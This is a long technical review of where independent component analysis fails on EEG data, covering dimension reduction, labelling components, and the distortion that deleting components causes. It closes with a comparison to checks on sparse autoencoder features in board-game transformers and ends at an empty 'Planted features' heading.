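In *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis* (2018), Artoni, Delorme and Makeig tested reducing data with PCA before ICA. They used the recordings from an earlier study by Delorme and colleagues, plus the one that study had excluded. They ran infomax after keeping 85, 95, 99 or 100% of the variance. About eight principal components were enough to hold 95% of the variance of 71 channels. They then counted dipole-like components and looked for two well-known rhythms, frontal theta and left-hemisphere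 mu, among the 14 volunteers.

| Variance kept | Components with residual variance below 15% | Components with residual variance below 5% | People with a frontal theta component | People with a left mu component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 99% | 23 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 85% | not given | not given | 4 | 0 |

(The abstract gives 30 and 10 components for the comparison between 100% and 95%, instead of 31 and 8.)

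The falling counts of dipole-like maps exaggerate the harm done by dimension reduction. Eight principal components can yield at most eight independent components, so eight dipole-like maps is about the most possible. The typical map was more dipole-like after the strictest reduction than without any.

The missing rhythms are better evidence. In one person, a mu component appeared when the team kept 99% of the variance but not at 95%. It accounted for more than 6% of the variance, although the added principal components held only about 4%, so part of the mu activity must have been already in the data kept at 95%, merged with other generators. The theta components that survived at 99% also had dipoles scattered 1.4 to 2.4 times as widely across people, depending on the axis.

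The largest artifacts were recovered better. Artoni and colleagues found components for vertical and horizontal eye movements at every level of retained variance in the one person whose maps they show. But the less variance they kept, the further the map of the horizontal component spread beyond the front of the head. A merge would produce this kind of spread, and deleting such a component changes channels that eye movements hardly affect.

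Reducing the data with PCA may do only modest harm when ICA is used just for cleaning. *Impact of reduced-dimensionality independent components analysis on event-related potential measurements* (2023) reports a registered analysis of 43 people who listened for rare tones while wearing 128 electrodes. Keeping 90% of the variance changed the average size of early responses to the tones. The effect on the reliability of the responses differed between two datasets, and the paper concludes that PCA reduction is justifiable with caution. The two studies are compatible, since a laboratory can remove blinks well enough for an averaged response and still lose a theta component that it wanted to study.

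Reducing the data's dimensions with PCA does no harm when it removes only redundancy. For example, subtracting the mean of two scalp channels from all the channels leaves the data with one fewer dimension, and PCA can remove the empty one. In a mailing-list reply, *Ghost ICs on EEG data*, Makeig (2020) advised against going below the data's true number of dimensions.

### Scalp maps that change

ICA learns one map per component. Suppose the cap slips and the blink's map shifts from (1.0, 0.3) to (1.0, 0.5), while W stays as it was. A 100 µV blink now produces 100 µV at the front and 50 µV at the back, and the components are

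u1 = (100 − 10)/0.94 = 96 µV and u2 = (50 − 30)/0.94 = 21 µV.

The alpha is only 10 µV, and the alpha component contains twice as much blink as alpha. Deleting the blink component leaves about 21 µV of the blink at the back of the head.

If both versions of the map occur in the training data and there are spare electrodes, ICA can use one component for the original map and another for the difference, (0, 0.2). The ballistocardiogram needs several components for this reason. Large body movements are harder to separate because their maps don't fit a few patterns. Delorme and colleagues state that ICA can't gather such artifacts into one or a few components, and advise removing the affected stretches of data before the decomposition.

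In *Identifying key factors for improving ICA-based decomposition of EEG data*, Klug and Gramann (2020) compared mobile with stationary experiments and obtained fewer brain components from people who moved. Movement shifts the scalp maps, but it also adds muscle generators and slow drifts, so we can't tell from the lower count alone which of these caused it.

### Generators that act together

If two generators always rise and fall in exact proportion, so that s2 = k s1, their joint contribution is

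a1 s1 + a2 s2 = (a1 + k a2) s1,

where a1 and a2 are their maps. This is one signal with one map, and no method that uses only the recording can separate it. Vertical saccades come close, because the eyelid moves with the eye. ICA can separate the lid from the rotating eyeball only if the lid sometimes moves alone, as it does in a blink, so a recording with vertical saccades and no blinks is likely to merge them.

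Partial dependence does subtler damage. Suppose the signals of a patch of motor cortex, c, and a neck muscle, m, both have unit variance and correlate at 0.5. FastICA and several other algorithms force their components to be uncorrelated, so they cannot return both. If one component is exactly c, the other is (m − 0.5c)/0.87. The recording is then

a_c c + a_m m = (a_c + 0.5 a_m) c + 0.87 a_m u2,

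where u2 is the muscle component. Deleting u2 leaves half of the muscle's amplitude in the part that follows the cortex, with the muscle's own map. This remainder rises and falls exactly with the brain signal, so an experimenter would take it for brain activity. Remainders of this kind could contribute to the poor source images that McMenamin and colleagues obtained after removing muscle components.

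Muscle and cortical signals more often strengthen at the same moments than share a waveform, and this can also prevent ICA from separating them. Suppose each signal is independent Gaussian noise multiplied by a shared amplitude that is high during a movement and low otherwise. The signals are uncorrelated, and each is far from Gaussian because it is mostly quiet with occasional bursts. After whitening, however, their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so the kurtosis is equal at every angle and ICA cannot find the right rotation.

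The strengths of real generators vary together only partly, so ICA can still use the variation they don't share to separate them. ICA reduced the muscle burst in Frølich and Dowding's pedal experiment. *Methods for motion artifact reduction in online brain-computer interface experiments*, a review, lists muscle activity that regularly follows a mental response as one of the cases where independence fails.

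### Signals close to Gaussian

Two generators with unit variance and kurtosis k1 and k2 give a signal at angle θ between them a kurtosis of

k(θ) = cos⁴θ k1 + sin⁴θ k2.

The blink's kurtosis of 20 made the correct rotation angle easy to find. For two background rhythms with kurtosis values of 0.3 and 0.2, the component's kurtosis is 0.3 at the correct angle and 0.125 at 45 degrees from it. This difference of 0.175 is hard to measure, because a kurtosis estimate from N independent samples of near-Gaussian data has a standard error of about √(24/N), which is 0.15 for 1,000 samples and 0.015 for 100,000. With 1,000 samples, sampling error determines the rotation, and the components are arbitrary mixtures of the two rhythms. Successive EEG samples are also correlated, so 100,000 of them carry much less information than 100,000 independent ones.

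A mixture of two rhythms looks like an ordinary component in a single run, but repeating the decomposition on resampled data reveals it. Artoni and colleagues did this with RELICA, which runs ICA on 50 sets of trials drawn at random with replacement and groups the resulting components by similarity. Each group's score is the average similarity within the group minus the similarity to all other components, so a perfectly repeatable component scores 100%. In the one volunteer shown as an example, the components for a blink, an alpha rhythm and a mu rhythm scored between 95 and 99%. The median across all volunteers was 90%, and it fell to 76% when the team first reduced the data to 95% of the variance.

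### Too few samples for the number of channels

The unmixing matrix for n electrodes has n² weights, so the amount of data ICA needs grows with n². LibreTexts' *A Quick Conceptual Overview of ICA* gives an informal rule from the developers of EEGLAB, a widely used EEG analysis program, that ICA needs at least 20 n² time points. At 250 samples per second, that is 82 seconds for 32 channels, 5.5 minutes for 64 and 22 minutes for 128.

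With far too little data, the weights have so much freedom that ICA can construct signals that look more independent than the real ones. In the extreme case, it can make the weighted sum of the electrodes nearly zero everywhere except at one moment. Such a spike in N samples has a kurtosis of about N, far higher than any generator's. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, describe these false spikes, which also occur when there is considerable noise. When power falls with frequency, as in EEG, neighbouring samples are too alike for a spike, so ICA produces a smooth bump instead. They argue that the strict ICA model cannot eliminate the bumps.

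Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018), in *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, applied ICA to two seconds of real EEG with a visible muscle artifact at nine frontal electrodes, and it separated the muscle from the brain signal. They then applied it to another two seconds with a visible muscle artifact, recorded from 111 electrodes. The resulting components consisted of occasional bumps that resembled neither EEG nor muscle, so every generator was split and every component mixed several generators. They recognised the failure by the components' appearance. Under the rule, 111 channels would need about 246,000 samples, but two seconds at 500 samples per second gives only 1,000.

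*Independent Component Analysis for Source Localization of EEG Sleep Spindle Components* reports something similar with 21 electrodes. The study looked for sleep spindles, bursts of faster waves that occur in light sleep, but the components were short wavelets with no spindle-like activity. Three ICA algorithms gave the same result. Too little data remains a possible cause. The researchers ruled it out because the components did not change when they upsampled the data by a factor of up to 16, but upsampling only interpolates between existing values and adds no information.

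The rule of 20 has little evidence behind it. Frank, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Requirements for EEG Independent Component Analysis Using AMICA*, tested it on random subsets of 10 n² to 60 n² time points from the 13 recordings in the 2012 comparison. Independence and the share of dipole-like maps generally improved up to about 50 n² without a clear plateau, but the gains were small. In each person, the mutual information removed varied by less than 31 bits per second, out of about 43,000, across all the subsets.

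The test probably makes short recordings look better than they are. Frank and colleagues drew time points from throughout the session, so even the smallest subset included blinks, rhythms and muscle activity from the full recording. A continuous three-minute recording contains neighbouring, similar samples and may include few blinks.

### Slow drifts

Sweat and drying gel make the voltage at an electrode drift over minutes. Jason Palmer, who helped develop AMICA, wrote in the mailing-list thread *filters, ICA and erp* (2011) that the main purpose of filtering before ICA is to remove these drifts, because they make the signal's mean change over time.

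Drifts cause errors in ICA because they contain very few independent values. If two distant electrodes drift steadily upwards for ten minutes for unrelated reasons, the drifts correlate perfectly and ICA merges them into one component. A third drift that rises and then falls may correlate with either by chance. A steady ramp also has a flat distribution, with a kurtosis of −1.2, so ICA readily separates it as a source, and its power can far exceed that of cortical signals. The effect also appears in Dimigen's recordings, where ICA trained without a strict high-pass filter left large eye signals behind.

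### When is a split an error?

Whether a component splits or merges generators depends on what counts as one generator. A blink component needs two dipoles, one for each eye, so if each eyeball is a generator, ICA has merged two. But both lids close at the same time, so for cleaning the recording it makes sense to treat the two eyes as one generator, and a component that contains both is correct.

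Paired areas of cortex are harder to judge. Delorme and colleagues show a component over the middle of the parietal cortex that probably reflects linked activity in the left and right hemispheres, whose facing surfaces lie next to each other. The left and right mu rhythms, however, came out as separate components. The maps don't show which outcome is right, but an experimenter can look for conditions in which the parts behave differently. For example, moving one hand tends to weaken mu more on the opposite side of the head, which is a good reason to keep the two mu components apart. If no condition ever separates two parts, treating them as one generator does little harm, except that a single dipole fitted to them may lie where there is no source.

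A wave that travels across the cortex has to be split. For a position p along its path, the wave is

sin(ωt − kp) = cos(kp) sin(ωt) − sin(kp) cos(ωt),

where ω and k set how fast it oscillates in time and along the path. The right side contains two fixed maps, cos(kp) and −sin(kp), with time courses a quarter of a cycle apart. One component can never hold the wave, so two components are the correct answer. But the two time courses have a kurtosis of −1.5 at every rotation, so ICA cannot choose one pair of maps over another. Repeated runs may return maps that lie at different points along the path, although each pair describes the same wave. A researcher who interprets one of the two components as a patch of cortex, and fits a dipole to it, is locating an accident of the algorithm.

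### What the remedies cost

More data helps with near-Gaussian signals and large numbers of channels, but it worsens the problem of maps that change during the recording. Sebek and colleagues note that the source of a muscle artifact often stays in place for less than a few seconds. Volunteers also tire, and in the first EEG study of ICA, the components became more correlated as people grew drowsy. Halving the number of electrodes cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter, but it leaves fewer components for the same generators. In the 2023 registered analysis, the version with 64 of the 128 electrodes was the only one that increased the measurement error.

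Filtering the training data works because applying the same filter to every channel doesn't change the mixing. If x = As, the filtered recording is A times the filtered sources. Dimigen could therefore apply a solution learned from filtered data to the unfiltered recording. The forum thread *Conflict of preprocessing recommendations* describes the same approach for filters at 1 Hz and 0.1 Hz. Artoni and colleagues recommend training on data filtered at about 1 Hz, which agrees with the results of Winkler, Debener and colleagues (2015) in *On the influence of high-pass filtering on ICA-based artifact reduction in EEG-ERP*. When participants move, Klug and Gramann advise cut-offs of up to 2 Hz, and higher ones for caps with more channels.

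Artoni and colleagues warn that ICA may not correctly separate the slow signals that were left out of the training data, because some generators may be active only at low frequencies. Adding extra copies of saccades to the training data, as Dimigen did, has a similar drawback. It gives the eye signals more influence over W and weak cortical generators correspondingly less.

Another approach is to fit several ICA models, each to a part of the recording where the maps stay fixed. After the cap slips in the example, a second model with the blink map (1.0, 0.5) would put all 100 µV into the blink component and none into alpha. AMICA can divide a recording this way, although Frank and colleagues did not use the option in their test. Each model has its own n² weights, so dividing the recording leaves fewer samples per weight. A session of 300,000 samples from 71 channels has about 60 samples per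 weight for one model, but only 20 if the session is divided equally among three. The researcher also has to match components across models, and a wrong match merges different sources.

Researchers can also group components into subspaces, sets whose members may depend on one another but not on the rest. The two halves of a travelling wave could form one subspace, as could the several components of an eye movement. Topographic ICA, from Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, builds on this idea by arranging the components so that neighbours may be active together. A subspace can be repeatable even when its individual components are not. But researchers have to decide how much dependence is enough to group components, and a loose rule would group the left and right mu rhythms. Deleting a larger group also removes more dimensions from the data, along with any brain activity in them.

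Sebek and colleagues kept the number of weights small without discarding dimensions. For each electrode, they ran ICA on that electrode and its nearest neighbours, removed the muscle components, and combined the overlapping results. If there are no muscle components to remove, this returns the recording unchanged, whereas reduction by PCA always loses part of it. They report that the method outperformed the available ICA methods on short recordings with many channels. However, each small ICA has perhaps 10 to 15 components to represent all the generators that reach its patch of scalp, so the method reduces the number of samples needed but worsens the shortage of electrodes.

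If dimension reduction is unavoidable, PCA isn't the only option. *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation* reports that choosing the dimensions with its spectral method gave better components than the alternatives tested, regardless of the number of sources extracted.

### Which checks catch a split, and which catch a merge?

When a generator is split, the component labeled as that generator contains only part of its activity, so researchers have to look for the rest elsewhere. They can remove the component and average the cleaned data around each blink, saccade or R peak, which is how Plöchl and colleagues found that a quarter of the muscle spike remained. They can also compare how the power of the components changes over time. Two parts of one generator rise in power together even if their waveforms are uncorrelated. Separate generators that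 work together do the same, so shared power identifies a pair worth checking but doesn't show whether it is one generator or two.

A merged component can stay active when its supposed generator is silent. An eye component that is active while the eyes are still, as in Dimigen's intervals of steady gaze, contains something else or has picked up noise. Similarly, a muscle component that gets stronger when the eyes close suggests a merge with alpha, since closing the eyes strengthens alpha and shouldn't affect the muscle. A poor dipole fit can also reveal a merge, but a good fit can't rule one out, because a single dipole fitted the response of both auditory cortices very well.

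Resampling detects errors that arise by chance, such as spikes, bumps and arbitrary rotations, but not merges that the data produce every time. In the walking study, six of the ten volunteers had a false brain component that recurred in both halves of their recordings.

A high correlation with a reference sensor can hide both errors. If the blink's standard deviation is five times that of the third generator, the blink component correlates with the true blink at 0.996. Yet deleting that component removes 85% of the third generator's amplitude at the front electrode and 26% at the back. After the blink's map shifts to (1.0, 0.5), the correlation stays almost the same, but a fifth of every blink goes into the alpha component.

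## Who labels the components, and what do labelling errors cost?

Most laboratories have no eye tracker, paralysed volunteers or electrodes inside the skull, so after running ICA, a person or a program has to label each component using only the component itself. The labeler can remove the wrong component, or remove the right one and still lose brain activity that ICA had merged into it.

### Four cues

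Labelers look at the scalp map, power spectrum, time course and equivalent dipole position. A blink component has its strongest weights at the forehead and large, rare peaks in its time course. A muscle component has a flat spectrum, and a heartbeat component has a spike about once a second. A brain component should have a dipole inside the brain and low residual variance. For example, *Cortical Functional Domains Show Distinctive Oscillatory Dynamic* discarded components by their maps and spectra, then kept those with a dipole inside the brain and residual variance below 15%. Snyder and colleagues recorded walkers whose brain signals were blocked and found nine false brain components that would have passed this dipole rule.

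Maps are a weak cue for blinks in particular, because activity from the frontal cortex can have nearly the same map. *A method for analyzing the ERP associated with high frequency ANT DBS*, a study of brain responses in patients with deep-brain stimulators, is one of the few published papers that describe how the labeler weighed the cues. A single researcher chose by eye which components to delete, "according to rather subjective decision making", and sometimes had to balance removing artifacts against distorting the EEG.

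### Agreement between experts

Campos Viola, Thorne and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-automatic identification of independent components representing EEG artifact*, measured how far experienced people agree. They had built CORRMAP, a program that takes one component chosen by the user as a template and finds components with similar maps in other recordings. They compared its choices with those of 11 ICA users from different laboratories, using the phi coefficient, which is a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no decisions:

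φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here a is the number of components that both users picked, b and c are the numbers that each picked alone, and d is the number that neither picked. If two users each pick 10 of 600 components, φ is about 0.80 when they share 8 picks and about 0.70 when they share 7.

For eye components, agreement (φ) was above 0.80 both among users and between users and CORRMAP. For heartbeat components, it was below 0.70 among users and below 0.65 between users and CORRMAP. The lower agreement on heartbeat components is unsurprising, since many recordings have no clear heartbeat component, and the heart's electric field and the pulse produce different components.

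High agreement shows that users apply the same criteria, but the criteria can be wrong. In the eye-tracking study by Plöchl and colleagues, the two experts agreed almost perfectly, but both missed about a fifth of the eye components.

### Classifiers that learn from experts

A trained classifier turns each component into a list of numbers, such as the kurtosis of its time course or its power in a frequency band, and learns which combinations go with which label. Stone, Tamburro and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Removal of Physiological Artifacts in EEG*, trained one on artifacts that 17 volunteers produced on cue. The volunteers blinked at a beep, followed a cross around a screen, clenched their jaws, moved their eyebrows and tilted their heads. The team ran ICA, and one expert labeled each component while a second checked the labels. They described each component by up to 14 features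 and trained a support vector machine for each type of artifact. This kind of classifier scores a new component z by its similarity to labeled examples zᵢ:

score(z) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b,

where yᵢ is +1 for an artifact and −1 for anything else, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The constant γ controls how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. A positive score means artifact. The team tested which features helped for each artifact and dropped the rest. On recordings from 22 athletes riding exercise bikes, the classifiers identified over 90% of the artifact components.

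That accuracy measures agreement with experts. If the experts consistently mislabel 5% of the components, a classifier that copies them perfectly scores 100% but still gets 5% of the components wrong. Stone and colleagues could have used the cue times as a check that did not depend on anyone's judgment of the components, but they trained on the expert labels. They also dropped recordings with few visible artifacts and kept only decompositions with clearly identifiable components, so the training examples were easier than those in an ordinary recording.

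ICLabel and IC_MARC, two widely used classifiers, were also trained on components that people had labeled. ICLabel gives the probability that a component belongs to each of seven categories: brain, eye, muscle, heart, line noise, channel noise and other. Each laboratory chooses how high a probability must be before it deletes a component. A high eye probability means that the component resembles those that people labeled as eye components, but it doesn't measure how much brain activity the component contains.

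### Choosing blink components automatically

Pontifex, Miskovic and Laszlo (2017), in *Evaluating the efficacy of fully automated approaches*, compared three programs that select blink components. EyeCatch compares the scalp map with a library of 3,452 maps of eye activity. ADJUST combines features of the map and the time course. The team's program, icablinkmetrics, uses only the time course. It looks for the component that most closely follows the blinks in an eye channel and whose removal reduces those blinks most.

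They first simulated 3,072 recordings with 28 channels, adding 20 blinks of known size to each. To find the true blink component, they deleted each component in turn and checked whether one deletion brought the data much closer to the blink-free original than the others. This identified the blink component in only 1,700 simulations, mostly because strong noise obscured the blinks in the rest. In those 1,700, icablinkmetrics found 72.6% of the blink components and never picked a wrong one. ADJUST found 97.8% and EyeCatch 91.8%, but more than a fifth of the components each selected were wrong.

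They then used 92 real recordings with 32, 64 or 128 channels and added three human observers with 12, 3 and 2 years of experience.

| Who chose | Blink components found, of 92 | Other components chosen | Share of choices that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| icablinkmetrics | 92 | 0 | 0% |
| EyeCatch | 92 | 89 | 49% |
| ADJUST | 89 | 198 | 69% |
| Observer, 12 years | 89 | 6 | 6% |
| Observer, 3 years | 81 | 15 | 16% |
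| Observer, 2 years | 81 | 48 | 37% |

ADJUST correctly left alone 96% of the components that were not blinks. But there were about 54 of these for every blink component, so the 4% it wrongly labelled as blinks outnumbered the real blink components by about two to one. Readers can miss this when a study reports only the share of correct decisions.

The less experienced observers did worst with 128 channels, where one found 5 of the 14 blink components and the other found 6. Pontifex and colleagues suggest this may be because EEGLAB's default plots leave out the electrode positions for caps of this size. In the 32-channel recordings, the three observers agreed 95% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.316. If both numbers describe the same decisions, about 93% agreement was expected by chance, because nearly everyone picked a blink component in nearly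 every recording.

The perfect score for icablinkmetrics should be discounted somewhat, because there was no independent record of which component was the blink. The reference was the choice of the most experienced observer, who had helped to design icablinkmetrics. A third researcher reviewed any disagreement after seeing what the programs had chosen. Some of EyeCatch's "wrong" choices may also have been sideways eye movements, which it does not distinguish from blinks. Picking the one component that best follows the eye channel does not show whether that component also contains brain activity.

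### What subtraction does to the rest of the data

Deleting a component subtracts its time course from every electrode, in proportion to its map, for the whole recording. If the component has the map a and the electrode weights w, the cleaned data are

x_clean = x − a(wᵀx).

Suppose a brain generator has the map b. After the deletion its map becomes

b − (wᵀb)a.

wᵀb is that generator's entry in the component's row of the matrix P. If the component is pure, wᵀb is zero and deleting the component leaves the generator's map unchanged. Otherwise, deleting it changes the generator's map by a multiple of the artifact's map. In the two-electrode example, deleting a blink component containing 0.3 alpha changed the alpha map from (0.2, 1.0) to (−0.1, 0.91), reversing alpha's sign at the front. This affects anything researchers calculate from the pattern across electrodes, including source estimates.

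Deleting a component that contains brain activity can also change a rhythm's phase, which is its position in its cycle at a given moment. Suppose two brain generators each contribute 5 µV of a 10 Hz rhythm to an electrode, the second a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) behind the first. Their sum lags the first by 45 degrees. If deleting an eye component removes half of the second generator's contribution, the lag falls to 27 degrees, and the rhythm at that electrode moves about 5 ms earlier.

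Montefusco-Siegmund, Maldonado and Devia (2013), in *Effects of ocular artifact removal through ICA decomposition on EEG phase*, compared EEG phase at 6, 10, 12 and 25 Hz before and after deleting the eye components. Their data came from one person who watched an ambiguous drawing of a cube for six minutes. The phase shifts varied with frequency and time, and were largest at low frequencies. Rebuilding the data from all the components changed nothing, so the shifts came from the deletion. In a simulation with four steady brain rhythms and an artificial blink, the shifts were much smaller, but still largest at low frequencies.

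The experiment is weak evidence that the correction damages the signal, because the corrected data were compared with data that still contained the blinks. A blink is a large, slow wave that disturbs the phase of low frequencies, so even a perfect correction would change the phase there. The simulation included the blink-free brain signal, which would have been the right reference, but the published comparison again used the contaminated signal.

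### Larger effects from damaged data

Bailey, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect of blink removal in trials without blinks, much as Dimigen had done with intervals of steady gaze. In one set of recordings, 63 people with 64-channel caps pressed a button for some stimuli ("Go") and withheld the response to others ("No-go"). In the other, 40 people judged whether pairs of words were related, and 27 of them had enough blink-free trials. The team excluded every trial within 400 ms of a blink's peak, and every trial in which the eye components contributed more than 50 µV at the forehead. Deleting the eye components should have changed almost nothing in the remaining trials.

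It did change the P3, a positive wave measured from 315 to 500 ms after the stimulus. At the middle of the forehead, the difference between Go and No-go trials grew from about 1 to about 2 µV. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, rose from 0.63 to 1.05. An experimenter who planned a new study from these numbers, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, would recruit about 10 people instead of about 22. Across all electrodes, the share of variance explained by the effect also rose, from 33% to 39%.

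Removing brain activity made the effect larger because it affected one condition more than the other. The No-go P3 comes from the front and middle of the head, and its dipole produces a negative voltage at the forehead. The eye components contained some of that negative voltage, so deleting them made the No-go trials more positive there and left the Go trials nearly unchanged. The word task measured the N400, which is larger after an unrelated word. The eye components contained part of that difference, so deleting them made the effect at the forehead smaller.

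Connectivity between the forehead and the back of the head, measured by how consistently one signal leads the other, was also higher after the deletion than in the untouched data. The single dipole that best fitted the P3 moved slightly but significantly towards the back of the head. Muscle components contained less of the brain's response, under 0.25 µV, and the amount was about equal in both conditions.

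Better labels would not have prevented this distortion. When Bailey and colleagues raised the ICLabel probability required to delete a component, the average error at the forehead in Go trials fell from 1.59 to 1.57. Regression, which deletes no components, distorted the word-task data as much as ICA did.

The main uncertainty is whether the removed activity came from the brain. Its map resembled an upside-down blink, but this doesn't show where it came from, because removing an eye component always removes activity with that component's map. The 50 µV limit was also generous. By Dimigen's figures for the rotating eye, a movement of about 3 degrees could stay below it. If people moved their eyes or lids slightly differently on No-go trials, part of the change came from correctly removing eye activity. Bailey and colleagues point out that the stimuli appeared straight ahead, so large movements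 were unlikely. The P3 dipole explanation fits the results well, but the team had no eye tracker to rule out eye or lid movements.

### Judging a pipeline by its effect size

If damage from cleaning can enlarge an effect, laboratories can't choose a cleaning method by looking for the largest effect, though many comparisons judge methods this way. Delorme's 2023 comparison of cleaning pipelines measured the percentage of electrodes with a significant difference between conditions. Automatically deleting eye and muscle components did not reliably raise the percentage, and only one of the optimised pipelines from four software packages beat simple high-pass filtering. De Cheveigné objected that this measure reduces a continuous difference to a yes or no at each electrode. Bailey and colleagues therefore used a measure of the whole scalp map.

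The objection concerns precision, but Bailey's results raise a more basic problem. The number of significant electrodes can rise with a pipeline that damages the data and fall with a better one. Delorme's finding is still a useful warning that removing components often doesn't improve statistical power enough to be worthwhile, but it can't show which pipeline best preserves the brain signal.

The same problem affects evidence in favour of ICA. *Estimating sensor-space EEG connectivity PART 2* (Miljevic, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which Bailey co-authored, looked for the best way to measure connectivity in the alpha band. It judged pipelines by how well they detected differences between age groups and how repeatable their results were. The best pipeline included ICA or a variant of it, but a consistent distortion could satisfy both criteria. *I see artifacts* (Kang, Chen and Wallraven,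 2024) found that ICA cleaning did not improve how well deep networks decoded EEG in three tasks. A network can also use eye movements or muscle activity to guess the task, so this result doesn't show that cleaning is useless.

In studies that stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses, ICA can change which responses researchers detect. *The impact of independent component analysis on TMS* (2026) compared recordings processed with and without ICA. After stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, fewer people had detectable responses at 30 and 40 ms without ICA, and the waves at 60 and 180 ms were larger. The wave at 100 ms hardly changed. Blinks probably explain much of the difference, so the study recommends removing them in a first round of ICA. But Bailey and colleagues also cite a concern from Atti, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the accuracy of ICA-based artifact removal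 from TMS-evoked potentials*, that ICA can remove some brain signal along with the artifact because several brain areas respond to the pulse together.

### Cleaning only the affected times or frequencies

Tou and colleagues cleaned muscle activity inside components instead of deleting them. Bailey and colleagues applied a similar idea to eye components. Their program uses ICLabel to find these components, and adds icablinkmetrics because in informal tests ICLabel sometimes labeled a blink component as brain. It then marks the times when an eye component is unusually active for at least 100 ms, plus 400 ms on either side of each blink. A wavelet transform, which breaks a signal into short waves of different lengths, provides an estimate v(t) of the artifact. The program subtracts

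m(t) v(t)

from the component's time course, where m(t) is 1 during marked times, 0 more than 200 ms away from them and rises or falls in a straight line in between. The gradual change prevents sudden jumps. For muscle components, the program keeps everything below 15 Hz and removes the rest. It leaves all other components in the data, including heartbeat components, so it is a poor choice for studying the brain's response to the heartbeat.

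In the blink-free Go trials, the average error at the forehead fell from 1.59 with ordinary deletion to 0.40. The effect across all electrodes was 34%, close to the 32% in comparable data that kept the eye components, and the dipole no longer shifted. Connectivity was closer to the untouched data but still significantly too high. Bailey, Hill and colleagues (2025) published the journal version under the same title and limited its conclusion to Go/No-go and N400 data.

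The targeted method is designed to leave the signal unchanged outside blinks, so it was almost certain to pass the test in blink-free trials. During a blink it removes as much as the older wavelet method, so it may still remove brain activity merged into the component. Bailey and colleagues also measured leftover blinks by dividing the signal's size during a blink by its size before and after. A ratio of 1 means that blinks no longer stand out. The targeted method scored 1.04 and ordinary deletion scored 1.15. But they acknowledge that the targeted method's advantage over the older wavelet method comes from preserving the signal outside the blinks, which makes the denominator larger.

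The muscle results have a similar weakness. In the Go/No-go data, an average of 1.4 trials per person still looked contaminated by muscle after targeted cleaning, compared with 4.0 after deletion and 40.2 with no muscle cleaning. Trials counted as contaminated if their spectrum was flat between 7 and 70 Hz. Targeted cleaning removes everything above 15 Hz from the flattest components, which makes the spectrum steeper whether the removed activity came from muscle or brain. This method suits averaged responses such as the P3, which are mostly slow, but does not protect the beta and gamma activity that muscle obscures.

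For connectivity analysis, Bailey and colleagues suggest leaving out the affected periods if eye artifacts are rare and don't coincide with the task. This requires neither labels nor decomposition, but it discards data, and people who blink often may have too little left. In the word task, 13 of the 40 volunteers did not have enough blink-free trials for the comparison.

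## Which of these checks have been run on neural network features?

Most of the EEG checks now have a counterpart for sparse autoencoder features. Researchers have compared features with variables known in advance, trained autoencoders on untrained networks, switched features off to see what changed, and tested whether a written description predicts when a feature is active.

### Board games as a reference signal

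The closest substitute for an eye tracker is a network that performs a task whose variables researchers can compute. OthelloGPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's discs. The network receives only the list of moves and predicts the next one. The rules determine the board after every move, so researchers can test whether a feature tracks the state of a particular square.

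Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, first checked that the activations contain the board. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads the activations directly and, unlike a sparse autoencoder, learns from the correct answers. From the 512 activations at one layer, the probe labeled squares as empty, mine or theirs with 99.4% accuracy. The team then compared eight types of autoencoder with 8,192 features each, of which about 180 to 260 were active at a time. The boards reconstructed from these features scored between 0.464 and 0.938, where 1 is perfect, so the type of autoencoder matters a great deal. However, the team chose versions with similar numbers of active features, not each type's best version, so a low score may understate what that type can do.

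The score comes from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, who defined two measures for chess and Othello networks. Both rely on precision and recall. For a feature and a board state such as "my disc is on this square", precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur when the state is present. Recall is the share of the state's occurrences on which the feature is active. A pure feature has high precision and a complete feature has high recall. A single number combines them:

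F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Coverage is the F1 of the best single feature for each board state, averaged over all states. Board reconstruction can use several features for each state. The team used 1,000 games to find the features with a precision of at least 0.95 for each state, then counted a state as present in 1,000 other games whenever any of its features was active.

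| Measure | Autoencoder, network with random weights | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from more than 500 autoencoders per game, so a typical autoencoder does worse. In Othello, the features together reconstruct the board almost perfectly, but the best single feature for a state reaches an F1 of only 0.52 on average. If such a feature had perfect precision, its recall would be 0.35, so it would miss the state about two times in three. A feature can therefore be precise but far from complete, with one square's state split among several features.

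A given coverage score is also easier to reach in Othello than in chess. A feature that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to how often the state occurs. Each player's discs occupy roughly a quarter of the squares, averaged over a game of Othello, so such a feature would score about 0.4. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 possible combinations of piece and square are present at once, so it would score at most 0.08. The 0.48 in chess is therefore better evidence of matching than the 0.52 in Othello, although an autoencoder need not contain an always-active feature, and the best autoencoder trained on a random Othello network scored only 0.27.

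Cao and colleagues also cite a 2024 report in which Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. Such counts depend on how close a match has to be, which is a reason to report precision and recall separately.

Compiled transformers would give an even stricter reference. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so every internal variable is known from the program. The tests of sparse autoencoders described here used games and synthetic data instead.

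### Planted features

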